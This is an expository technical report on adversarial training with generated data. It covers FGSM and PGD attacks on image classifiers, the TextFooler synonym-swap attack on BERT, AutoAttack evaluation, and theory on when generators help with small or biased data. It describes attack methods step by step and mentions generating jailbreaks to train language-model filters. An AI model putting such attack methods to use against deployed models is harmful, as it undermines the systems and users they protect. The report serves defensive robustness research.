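# Training on generated data as a defence against adversarial attacks, and its limits when the original data are few or biased

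## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and generated data

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the most studied kind, the evasion attack, the attacker changes the input rather than the model, for example by faintly altering a photograph or swapping a few words in a sentence. (Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, are a separate subject.) The usual targets are classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs altered by an attack. This requires a lot of data, and researchers increasingly use generated data to supply it. These data come from a generator, a model that produces new examples resembling the ones it trained on. How much they help depends heavily on the data used to train the generator.

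### One image and one sentence

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, then labelled it a gibbon. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the pictures with the classifier's confidence scores, which were 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it.

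Goodfellow and colleagues computed the noise from the network's loss, the number that measures how wrong its output is. For every pixel value, they worked out whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss, then moved every value the same tiny distance in the harmful direction. They called this the fast gradient sign method. It works because small changes add up. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, shifting each input by ε in the harmful direction moves the output by ε*mn*. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a shift of 8/255 in each moves the output of such a model by about 96 times the average weight size. With random noise of the same size, the changes mostly cancel out.

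Words can't be changed by faint amounts, so attacks on text have to replace them outright. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked text classifiers with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms. In the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality," it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. TextFooler finds the most influential words by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the classifier's score falls. It then tries synonyms for those words, keeping only those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence close in meaning by an automatic measure. The attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model that the team had trained to classify film reviews,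 from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six.

Both examples are adversarial examples: inputs altered or written on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. For the idea to make sense, the right answer has to stay the same, so researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. For images the usual budget caps the change to each pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. (This is the ℓ∞, or "L-infinity", budget. An ℓ2 budget instead caps the overall Euclidean distance between the two images.)

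The budget is much less reliable for text, because no simple number guarantees that a sentence keeps its meaning. Jin and colleagues found that human judges gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time. By contrast, in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT. They estimated from the ratings that 96% to 99% of the attacks failed to preserve meaning. The two tests measure different things, since a review can keep its overall sentiment even when a particular swap changes the meaning. Still, some of the "robustness" that text defences gain may be a tolerance for garbled sentences.

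### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the loss small on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, δ the perturbation, *S* the set of perturbations within the budget and *L* the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation in *S* that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the parameters that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over the data.

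Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated and smaller-stepped version of the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, they used a budget of 8, a step size α of 2 and seven steps. Suppose one pixel value in the original image is 120. The budget confines it to the range 112–128, and PGD starts it at a random point in that range, say 125. If the gradient of the loss at this value is +0.003, the value rises by 2, to 127, because only the gradient's sign counts. If the next gradient is also positive, the step would take the value to 129, so the projection Π returns it to 128. PGD changes all 3,072 values in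 the image this way at once. After seven steps, the altered image goes into training with its original label, and an ordinary training step adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on it. Adversarial training differs from adding a fixed set of attacked images to the data because PGD starts afresh against the updated network each time the same photograph comes up.

In this experiment, adversarial training lowered the network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For the adversarially trained network, it was 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Because the result depends on the attack, a robust accuracy figure is of little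 use unless the attack is named.

### Measuring robustness

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this is intractable in general. Testing with any real attack gives only an upper bound, because the attack may miss perturbations that a better one would find. A badly tuned attack makes a weak model look strong.

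Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 published models and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers in nearly every case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Their tool, AutoAttack, has become the standard test. Users don't have to tune it, which removes the risk of tuning it badly. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different measures of error. Another looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The last, Square Attack, queries the model thousands of times and uses no gradients, which helps against models whose gradients are misleading.

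RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack. It uses a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the related hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Bunzel (2026) examined 186 models from the leaderboard in *VanillaBench*. The most robust model at the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so an attacker can still fool it on nearly one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Adversarially trained models at that budget had an average clean accuracy 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. These averages are rough because about half of Bunzel's comparisons across the leaderboard are between models whose designs are similar but not identical.

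Why should there be a trade-off at all? Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error covers the inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error covers the inputs it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary, where its answer changes, for a perturbation within the budget to move them across. In a toy example, a line is divided into stripes with alternating labels, each as wide as the budget. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can fool it everywhere because a perturbation within the budget can always move a point into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but attacks cannot increase its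 error.

Their training method, TRADES, follows the same split. One term of its loss penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs, and the other penalises any difference between the model's outputs on an input and on its attacked copy, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. A weight between the terms sets how much clean accuracy to give up. Many current recipes keep this loss. For instance, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) combines TRADES with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 and a large set of generated images.

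### Why more data

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data falls while the fit to the training data keeps improving. Ordinary deep learning mostly avoids this problem. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice et al., 2020) documents it in a CIFAR-10 model whose robust test error was 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, but rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Stopping early avoids this rise, and in the paper's experiments plain PGD training with early stopping did about as well as TRADES.

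Overfitting usually indicates a shortage of data, and most of the literature supports that explanation here. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers and concluded that a model needs more training samples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone, and more still when each input consists of many numbers. However, much of the underlying theory concerns very simple artificial distributions, and most of the experiments use images.

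An easy way to get more training images is to alter existing ones. Random flips and crops help adversarial training. But Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) note in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that stronger alterations, such as blanking out patches or blending two images, had brought no further benefit to adversarial training, although they help ordinary training. They attribute this to how close an altered copy stays to its original. They wanted samples from the same distribution as the training set that don't duplicate it, which a good generator roughly provides.

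### Generators

One of the three families of generator relevant here is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. One network learns to turn random numbers into images, and the other learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The "adversarial" in the name refers to this competition, not to adversarial examples. GANs generate images quickly, but the images often vary less than the training data.

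A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. Most recent work on robust image classifiers uses diffusion models.

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text and writes by repeating that prediction. Given an instruction or a few examples, it can produce film reviews, paraphrases, or jailbreaks (prompts that get another language model to give content it is trained to refuse). Developers use such text to train the filters that guard language models. They usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim.

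The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the common measure of an image generator's quality. The evaluator passes real and generated images through a fixed network called Inception, summarises each set of outputs by its mean and spread, and computes the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the real ones. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, compared a diffusion model with an FID of 3.17 to a newer one with an FID of 1.97. The two models' images look the same to a person, but the newer model's samples trained better classifiers. FID has two weaknesses that matter when data are scarce. It ignores labels, and it would give a very good score to a generator that merely reproduced its training images.

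### The basic procedure

Nearly all the methods are variations on one sequence:

1. Fit a generator to the training data, or obtain one that somebody else has trained.
2. Draw samples from it, often millions.
3. Give each sample a label.
4. Mix the samples with the real data.
5. Run adversarial training on the mixture, attacking real and generated inputs alike.

Labels for generated images can come from a classifier or from the class given to the generator. Gowal and colleagues used a generator that doesn't take a class as input, then had an ordinary, non-robust classifier assign each image a pseudo-label. Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional generator and labelled each image with the class it was generated for, such as "dog". With either method, some labels will be wrong because the classifier or the generator makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem on CIFAR-10 by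 generating 5 million images, scoring them with an ordinary classifier and keeping the highest-scoring fifth in each class.

Two separate measures describe how much generated data is used in training. The synthetic ratio is the number of generated samples added per real sample, so adding one million generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 gives a ratio of 20. The real share is the fraction of each training batch that consists of real samples. Wang and colleagues used a real share of 0.3 with one million generated images, so each pass of 50,000 images contained 15,000 real and 35,000 generated ones. Over their 400 passes, each real image was used about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times. Generating more images at the same real share does not change the length of training, but each generated image is used less often.

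The names and symbols are a mess. Wang and colleagues call their 0.3 an "original-to-generated ratio", but a true ratio of 0.3 to 1 would put only about 11,500 real images in each pass. The letter α is worse. For Gowal and colleagues it is the real share:

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{adversarial loss on real data}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{adversarial loss on generated data})$$

Mądry and colleagues used α for the step size of the attack, as did Huang and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues used it for the weight on unaltered images. Where α describes an amount of generated data, it may be a share or a ratio. A value above 1 must be a synthetic ratio, since a share cannot exceed 1.

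### Two kinds of generator

Everything about small or biased data turns on what the generator itself trained on.

Gowal and colleagues deliberately trained their generators only on the classifier's own training set, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Such a generator adds no new observations. Its samples recombine what the training set holds, guided by the assumptions built into the generator's design. Surprisingly, these samples can still raise robust accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 they raise it considerably.

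In the other case, the generator was trained on external data, meaning data outside the classifier's training set. Its samples can then contain information that the classifier's data lacked, so an improvement may come mostly from the extra data rather than from generating samples. Language models nearly always fall into this case because they are pretrained on huge amounts of text.

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. The results below use the same classifier design and a budget of 8/255, with a baseline that Gowal and colleagues had trained.

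| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet only | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| plus 1 million images, generator trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| plus 1 million images, generator pretrained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

With the same number of generated images, robust accuracy rose by 1.8 points using one generator and 9.7 points using the other. The share of real images differed too, at 0.4 with the first generator and 0.2 with the second, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. External data can also enter through the classifier, as in the ImageNet experiments by Huang and colleagues, which started with classifiers that had already undergone large-scale pretraining.

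### Cleaning inputs at test time

A generator can also be used for purification, which cleans each input just before classification and leaves the classifier's training unchanged. Defense-GAN searches for the image nearest to the input among those its GAN can produce, and classifies that image instead. Diffusion purification adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

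The idea has a poor record. A gradient-based attack relies on computing how the final answer changes when a pixel changes. A search loop or fresh random noise between the input and the answer makes that hard to compute, so standard attacks fail and the defence looks strong, even though the adversarial examples still exist. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, can often find them, for instance by averaging gradients over many random draws. Gowal and colleagues count Defense-GAN among the defences that adaptive attacks have broken, and Huang and colleagues report that the randomness in diffusion purification has proved vulnerable in the same way. Purification is also slow. Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes at least tens of times the usual computation per prediction.

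RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers that use randomness or an optimisation loop when they make a prediction. Croce and colleagues concede that this may bias the leaderboard, and that randomness can help in some defences. Training on generated data avoids the issue because the generator is used only for training, and the deployed classifier is an ordinary network that AutoAttack can test directly.

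### What "small" and "biased" mean

A small training set has perhaps dozens or hundreds of examples per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A generator trained on so few examples may memorise them, in which case its samples add almost nothing to the original data.

Data can be biased in several ways. In long-tailed data, a few classes have many examples and the others have few, so a generator has the fewest examples to train on in the classes that most need extra data. Some conditions may be missing entirely. If every photograph of a road sign was taken on a sunny day, a generator trained only on those photographs cannot learn how signs look in rain. The data may also contain a misleading correlation. If nearly all the cows stand on grass, a classifier can score well by recognising grass, and a generator trained on the same pictures will mostly produce more cows on grass.

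The last form concerns the attacks. A text classifier or filter often trains on a collection of known attacks, and a generator working from that collection may produce many variants of the same few tricks. Mądry and colleagues found a similar problem with images. At larger perturbation budgets, networks trained only against the one-step fast gradient sign method overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

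## Mathematical results on when generated data can help

The argument for generated data starts from the claim that a robust classifier needs more training examples than an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple artificial distribution in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Later researchers used the same distribution to study whether the extra examples need labels.

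### The sample cost of robustness

In their Gaussian model, each input is a list of *d* numbers and belongs to one of two equally likely classes, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1. The inputs of each class scatter around that class's mean:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector μ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. Each number in an input also carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). With 10,000 numbers per input, d^(1/4) is 10, so the noise can easily hide the class in any single number, and a classifier has to combine many of them.

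Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a classifier built from one labelled example gets at most 1% of inputs wrong, with high probability. The classifier multiplies the example *x* by its label *y* to get a weight vector *w* = *yx*, then classifies each new input *x*′ by the sign of *w*·*x*′. The agreements between *w* and a new input of the same class add up to about *d*, while the noise in the total is only a small fraction of *d*.

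An attacker makes the task harder. With a budget of ε per number, the attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and when the weights come from a single example, most of that sum is noise. Averaging *n* examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n, so the noise gives the attacker a reduction of roughly εdσ/√n. To keep this below *d*, the classifier needs more than about ε²σ² examples. Since σ is proportional to d^(1/4), that means

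$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

This rough argument gives the same rate as the theorem, which covers budgets from d^(−1/4)/4 up to 1/4. For smaller budgets, one example is enough for robustness too. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log *d* examples, every learning algorithm, whatever the model's architecture, has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is hardly better than always giving the same answer.

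For a fixed perturbation budget, the number of extra examples needed for robustness grows with √d, so inputs with four times as many numbers need twice as many examples. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The theorems leave the constants unspecified, so we can't use them to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 should have.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every number in the data is +1 or −1, much as the pixels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 removes any small perturbation, and then needs only one example. This fits the experiments of Schmidt and colleagues, in which adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10,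 their network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, compared with about 87% on clean ones.

### Extra data without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that in the Gaussian model the extra examples don't need labels. They rescaled the model so that n₀ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary classifier with an error of at most one third. With labelled data only, their simple averaging classifier reaches a robust error of 0.1% once it has

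$$n \ge n_0\cdot 4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

examples. Their alternative is self-training. First, train an ordinary classifier on the n₀ labelled examples. Use it to give every unlabelled input a pseudo-label, then average the inputs multiplied by their pseudo-labels to get the final weights. This reaches the same robust error with n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(d/n₀) times as many unlabelled ones. The constant in the proof is 72 times larger, but the rate is the same and the number of labels no longer grows with the dimension.

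Pseudo-labels from such a weak classifier are still good enough. The final weight vector is the true mean μ multiplied by the average agreement between pseudo-labels and true labels (counting agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1), plus averaged noise. Wrong pseudo-labels shorten the μ term without changing its direction. Carmon and colleagues show that the average agreement stays above 1/6 with high probability, while the noise shrinks towards zero as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

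If only a share *q* of the unlabelled inputs carry any signal, the method needs 1/*q* times as many relevant inputs as it would if all of them did, and so 1/*q*² times as many inputs in total. For example, if half the inputs are irrelevant, it needs four times as many in total.

An experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, supports the idea that inputs matter more than labels. Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 images, with their labels removed, to a labelled set of 73,000, and robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. However, the added images were real photographs, and a generator fitted to the labelled images cannot supply new observations of this kind.

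### What a fitted generator cannot add

The simplest version of the problem is to estimate an unknown average μ from *n* real measurements with variance σ². Their sample mean x̄ has an error variance of σ²/n. Now fit a generator to the measurements, namely a Gaussian with mean x̄ and (to keep things simple) the correct variance σ². Draw *m* samples from it and average them. The result differs from μ for two independent reasons:

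$$\bar{x}_{\text{gen}}-\mu = \underbrace{(\bar{x}-\mu)}_{\text{variance }\sigma^2/n} + \underbrace{(\bar{x}_{\text{gen}}-\bar{x})}_{\text{variance }\sigma^2/m}$$

The variances add, so the error variance is σ²(1/n + 1/m). Drawing more samples shrinks the second part only, and the total never falls below σ²/n. With *n* = 100 and *m* = 10,000:

| Data averaged | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 100 real samples | 0.0100σ² |
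| 10,000 samples from the fitted generator | 0.0101σ² |
| 10,000 new real samples | 0.0001σ² |

The generated samples give a slightly worse estimate of the mean than the 100 measurements they were generated from. Pooling them with the real samples doesn't help, because the pooled average is still the real samples' average, x̄, plus some extra noise. Treating the 10,100 pooled samples as independent measurements would also mean underestimating the error variance by a factor of about 100.

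Real generators make systematic errors too. Suppose that the generator's mean is off by a bias *b*, so that its samples centre on x̄ + *b*. The expected squared error becomes

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)+b^2$$

and no number of samples removes the last term. A bias of 0.2σ adds 0.04σ², four times the error of the original 100 measurements. The bias may also be in the measurements themselves, for instance if someone took all of them on sunny days. In that case x̄ is already wrong, and a perfectly fitted generator will reproduce the mistake.

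A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can improve a CIFAR-10 classifier. The preceding argument implies that this is impossible, so some step in it must fail for deep networks. One way to find that step is to ask what properties generated data would need to replace real data entirely.

### Sufficient conditions

Gowal and colleagues compare two classifiers. One gets ideal adversarial training on the true distribution *P* with true labels *f\**(*x*). The other trains on the generator's distribution *G* with pseudo-labels *h*(*x*) from an ordinary, non-robust classifier. Write 𝒳 for the set of realistic inputs and *S* for the perturbations within the budget, and assume that no realistic input lies within the budget of a realistic input with a different label. For a model with limited capacity, two conditions are enough for the second classifier to match the first:

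- **Accurate labelling:** *h*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in 𝒳.
- **A faithful distribution:** *G*(*W*) = *P*(*W*) for every measurable region *W* of 𝒳.

The proof is short. Under these conditions the two training problems are identical, so they have the same solutions.

A model with unlimited capacity doesn't need a faithful distribution. Accurate labelling is still necessary for the proof, but two weaker conditions replace the other one:

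- **No mislabelled near-realistic samples:** *G*({*x* + δ : *x* ∈ 𝒳, δ ∈ *S*, *h*(*x* + δ) ≠ *h*(*x*)}) = 0.
- **Coverage:** *G*(*W*) > 0 for every open region *W* of 𝒳.

The first of these conditions rules out generated samples that lie within the budget of a realistic input but carry a different label. Formally, the probability of such samples must be zero, though in practice the hope is that they are few. Gowal and colleagues argue that random sampling will rarely produce one, since even strong attacks that can only query a model need thousands of queries to find an adversarial example. Without such conflicts, a sufficiently flexible model can fit every generated sample and its whole neighbourhood. Coverage then ensures that the fit extends to every realistic input. Most of the generated images can be unrealistic, because a model with unlimited capacity can fit those too. This explains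 how Gowal and colleagues got a small gain even from blurry images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class.

A small training set makes all of these conditions harder to meet. A labeller trained on a few dozen images per class makes more mistakes. A generator that memorises its training images assigns no probability to the rest of 𝒳, which violates both faithfulness and coverage. Long-tailed data cause the same problems in the rare classes.

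Coverage fails when the data are missing a condition, such as rain in the road-sign example. In the cow example, a labeller that relies on grass to identify cows may also mislabel the rare generated cows that stand on sand.

Coverage is also a weaker requirement than it sounds. Many generators, including a fitted Gaussian, give every possible image some tiny probability, so they satisfy it on paper. But if a region has a probability of one in ten million, a set of one million generated images will miss it about 90% of the time. The condition is only useful with unlimited samples, and it puts no number on how much a partial failure costs. (Gowal and colleagues weakened the conditions experimentally and found that networks tolerate a good deal of imperfection.)

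### How far robustness transfers

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, did put a number on the failure. They define the average robustness of a classifier *h* as the expected distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,P)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

Their main theorem bounds how much this can change between the generated and the real distribution:

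$$|\mathrm{Rob}(h,G)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,P)| \le \mathrm{cwd}(P,G)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance. For each class, it is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing real inputs with generated ones, and these values are averaged over classes. The theorem follows from the triangle inequality. An attacker could fool the classifier on a real image by moving it to its generated partner and then to the partner's nearest adversarial example, so the real image can't be further from an adversarial example than those two steps combined. The same argument works with the real and generated images swapped.

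If a classifier has an average robustness of 5 units on generated images, and the generated and real distributions are 2 units apart, its average robustness on real images is at least 3. If they are 6 units apart, the bound guarantees nothing. Mixing in real data reduces the distance at least in proportion to its share, so a mixture that is 30% real is at most 0.7 times as far from the real distribution. Sehwag and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be improved in general, since for any given classifier some generated distribution reaches it exactly. A particular training method might still do much better than the bound guarantees.

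The theorem has two limitations for this report's purposes. It assumes that real and generated data have the same class shares, which is false when someone uses a generator to rebalance a long-tailed dataset. It also concerns the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, which doesn't determine robust accuracy. If that distance is 5 for every input, an attacker with a budget of 1 never succeeds. If it is 0 for half the inputs and 10 for the rest, the average is still 5, but the same attacker succeeds on half of them.

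The distance is also hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues use a substitute called ARC. They train a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both, and measure how quickly its accuracy falls to 50% as the allowed perturbation grows. A fast fall means the distributions are close. The attack is essential because, without it, a four-layer network could tell every tested generator's images from real ones almost perfectly. They report that ARC predicts which generators' images produce the most robust classifiers, whereas FID does not.

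### Label errors and generator errors

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, explain why generated data help adversarial training in particular. They study linear and logistic regression, where they can calculate the leading terms of the error instead of only bounding it.

In ordinary linear regression, pseudo-labels are useless. Fit a line, use it to label new inputs, refit on everything, and apart from noise the same line comes back. Adversarial training differs because the best robust model depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on how labels depend on inputs. When the inputs follow a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and θ₀ is the best ordinary model, the best robust model against an ℓ2 attack is

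$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

for some positive λ that depends on the budget. In effect, the robust model relies less on directions in which the inputs barely vary, since a small perturbation looks large there. With λ = 1, it keeps 90% of the weight in a direction with variance 9 but only 20% in a direction with variance 0.25. Estimating Σ takes inputs and no labels, so this is where unlabelled or generated data can contribute.

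Xing and colleagues split the excess error under attack into a label error, caused by wrong pseudo-labels, a generator error, caused by the difference between *G* and *P*, and a cross term between the two. As the attack gets stronger, the label error becomes small compared with the total error of ordinary adversarial training. The generator error is a squared bias plus a variance, as in the estimate of a mean, and more samples remove the variance but not the bias.

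A few samples from a poor generator can still help, because they reduce the variance by more than their bias adds to the error. Xing and colleagues prove this for a generator that is independent of the classifier's training data. The earlier example, with 100 measurements and a generator with a bias of 0.2σ, shows why independence matters when the real and generated averages are combined. If the generator was fitted to the same 100 measurements, the best weight for its samples is zero. If it was fitted to separate data and centres on μ + *b*, the best weight is about 0.2, and the expected squared error falls from 0.0100σ² to 0.0080σ². Using the generated samples alone would raise it to 0.0401σ².

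Xing and colleagues show that, in their setting, a larger generated set always lowers the error if the generated data are given the best weight. Without that weight, more data can raise the error. They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with 1,000 labelled images and a varying number of unlabelled ones, half of which showed other objects. With 2,000 unlabelled images at full weight, robust accuracy was 76.1%, a little lower than with 200. An algorithm that adjusted the weight during training raised it to 79.4%. With 18,000 unlabelled images, accuracy was 86.2% at full weight and 87.7% with the adjusted weight. Real photographs of the wrong objects stood in for the output of a poor generator, so the experiment tests the weighting better than it tests generated images.

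### A penalty for unrealistic data

The most recent bound comes from Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, who consider generators trained only on the classifier's own training set. It concerns ordinary accuracy, with no attacker. They extend a result by Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*. Let *n* be the number of real images, α the synthetic ratio and *M* the largest possible loss. Up to a constant factor, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained classifier's excess risk (how far its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible for its type of model) is at most

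$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,M\,d_{TV}(P,G)\;+\;M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)n}}\;+\;\text{(other terms)}$$

The other terms cover the classifier's training error, its sensitivity to single training points and the generator's sensitivity to single training points.

The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *G* assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Nobody can compute it for images, but it is at least as large as the difference between a classifier's error rates on real and generated images. Kua and Song used such differences on CIFAR-10 to estimate lower bounds of 0.03 and 0.10 for two diffusion models and 0.77 for a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator that produces blurry images.

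When the loss is the error rate, *M* is 1. For the diffusion model at 0.10, with one generated image per real image, the factor 2α/(1+α) is 1, so the penalty is at least 0.10, or ten percentage points of error. With 20 generated images per real one, the factor rises to 1.90 and the penalty to at least 19 points.

Kua and Song trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. With δ = 0.05, doubling the data reduces the second term from 0.0082 to 0.0058, a benefit of about a quarter of a percentage point. Even the better diffusion model, at 0.03, has a penalty of at least three points. The comparison is rough because the bound hides constants, but the bound gives no reason to expect an improvement. Yet accuracy rose for three of the four classifier designs that Kua and Song tested when they used that diffusion model to add one generated image per real one.

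With less data, both terms get larger. At a fifth of the training set, the gain from doubling the data is about half a point. But the generator also has less to learn from, so the data it produces are worse, and the estimated distance for the first diffusion model rises from 0.10 to 0.28.

Total variation is also a crude measure of harm. In DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, one of the seven classes makes up 67% of the training data. An added set with equal numbers of images per class is therefore more than 0.5 away from the real distribution, however realistic the images are. That distance implies a large penalty, but the user may want to rebalance the classes. Kua and Song found that adding class-balanced copies of real images, altered by conventional means, improved accuracy on DermaMNIST.

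The penalty would also apply to robust error, since the proof of that step requires only a bounded loss, and the loss under the worst allowed perturbation is bounded too. But the terms for sensitivity to single training points would need a separate analysis for adversarial training.

### Why a fitted generator can help anyway

Resampling can't improve on the sample mean, which already makes the best use of the 100 measurements. But a deep network trained adversarially on 50,000 photographs can fit attacked training images almost perfectly and still fail on half the attacked test images, so a better procedure could probably do much better with the same data. Generated images add no observations, but they can change which network the training produces, out of the many that fit the data.

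One reason generated data may help is that the generator has built-in assumptions about the inputs. Xing and colleagues give a worked case in which the generator learns from the classifier's own training inputs. If numbers far apart in the input are nearly uncorrelated, as distant pixels might be, a generator that uses this fact can estimate the covariance matrix Σ much more accurately than one that treats every correlation as equally plausible. For an input of 3,072 numbers, Σ has about 4.7 million separate entries, but only about 34,000 would remain if correlations were limited to numbers within ten positions of each other. Under suitable conditions, the error from the generator then becomes negligible next to the error from having limited labels. Plain adversarial training has no obvious way to use the same knowledge. However, the assumption has to be true, and the result depends on it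 more when data are few.

Smoothing is another candidate. A generator that doesn't simply memorise spreads its samples around and between the training images. The effect is easy to calculate for a linear model with squared loss. Add random noise η with variance *s*² per number to an input and keep its label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w\cdot(x+\eta))^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2+s^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The noise acts as a penalty on large weights. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can move this model's output by ε‖w‖, so smaller weights also weaken the attack. This benefit requires no new information. A generator's variations are more structured than random noise, and the calculation doesn't show how much of the benefit in a deep network comes from this effect. Too much smoothing does harm, because samples that cross into another class carry wrong labels.

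A third proposal is that generated data help by reducing overfitting. Zheng and colleagues prove that for Gaussian mixtures, and under their assumptions for GANs, generated data don't make the error bound shrink faster as the real dataset grows, but can lower it by a constant factor when the training set is small and overfitting is severe. With plenty of real data, the gain is small and may become a loss. Their experiments measured ordinary accuracy. GAN images helped a lot when the training set was small and overfitting severe, but barely helped or did harm when the training already used flips and similar standard alterations. Adversarial training overfits much more than ordinary training, so it may gain from generated data where ordinary training does not, but the theorem doesn't cover adversarial training.

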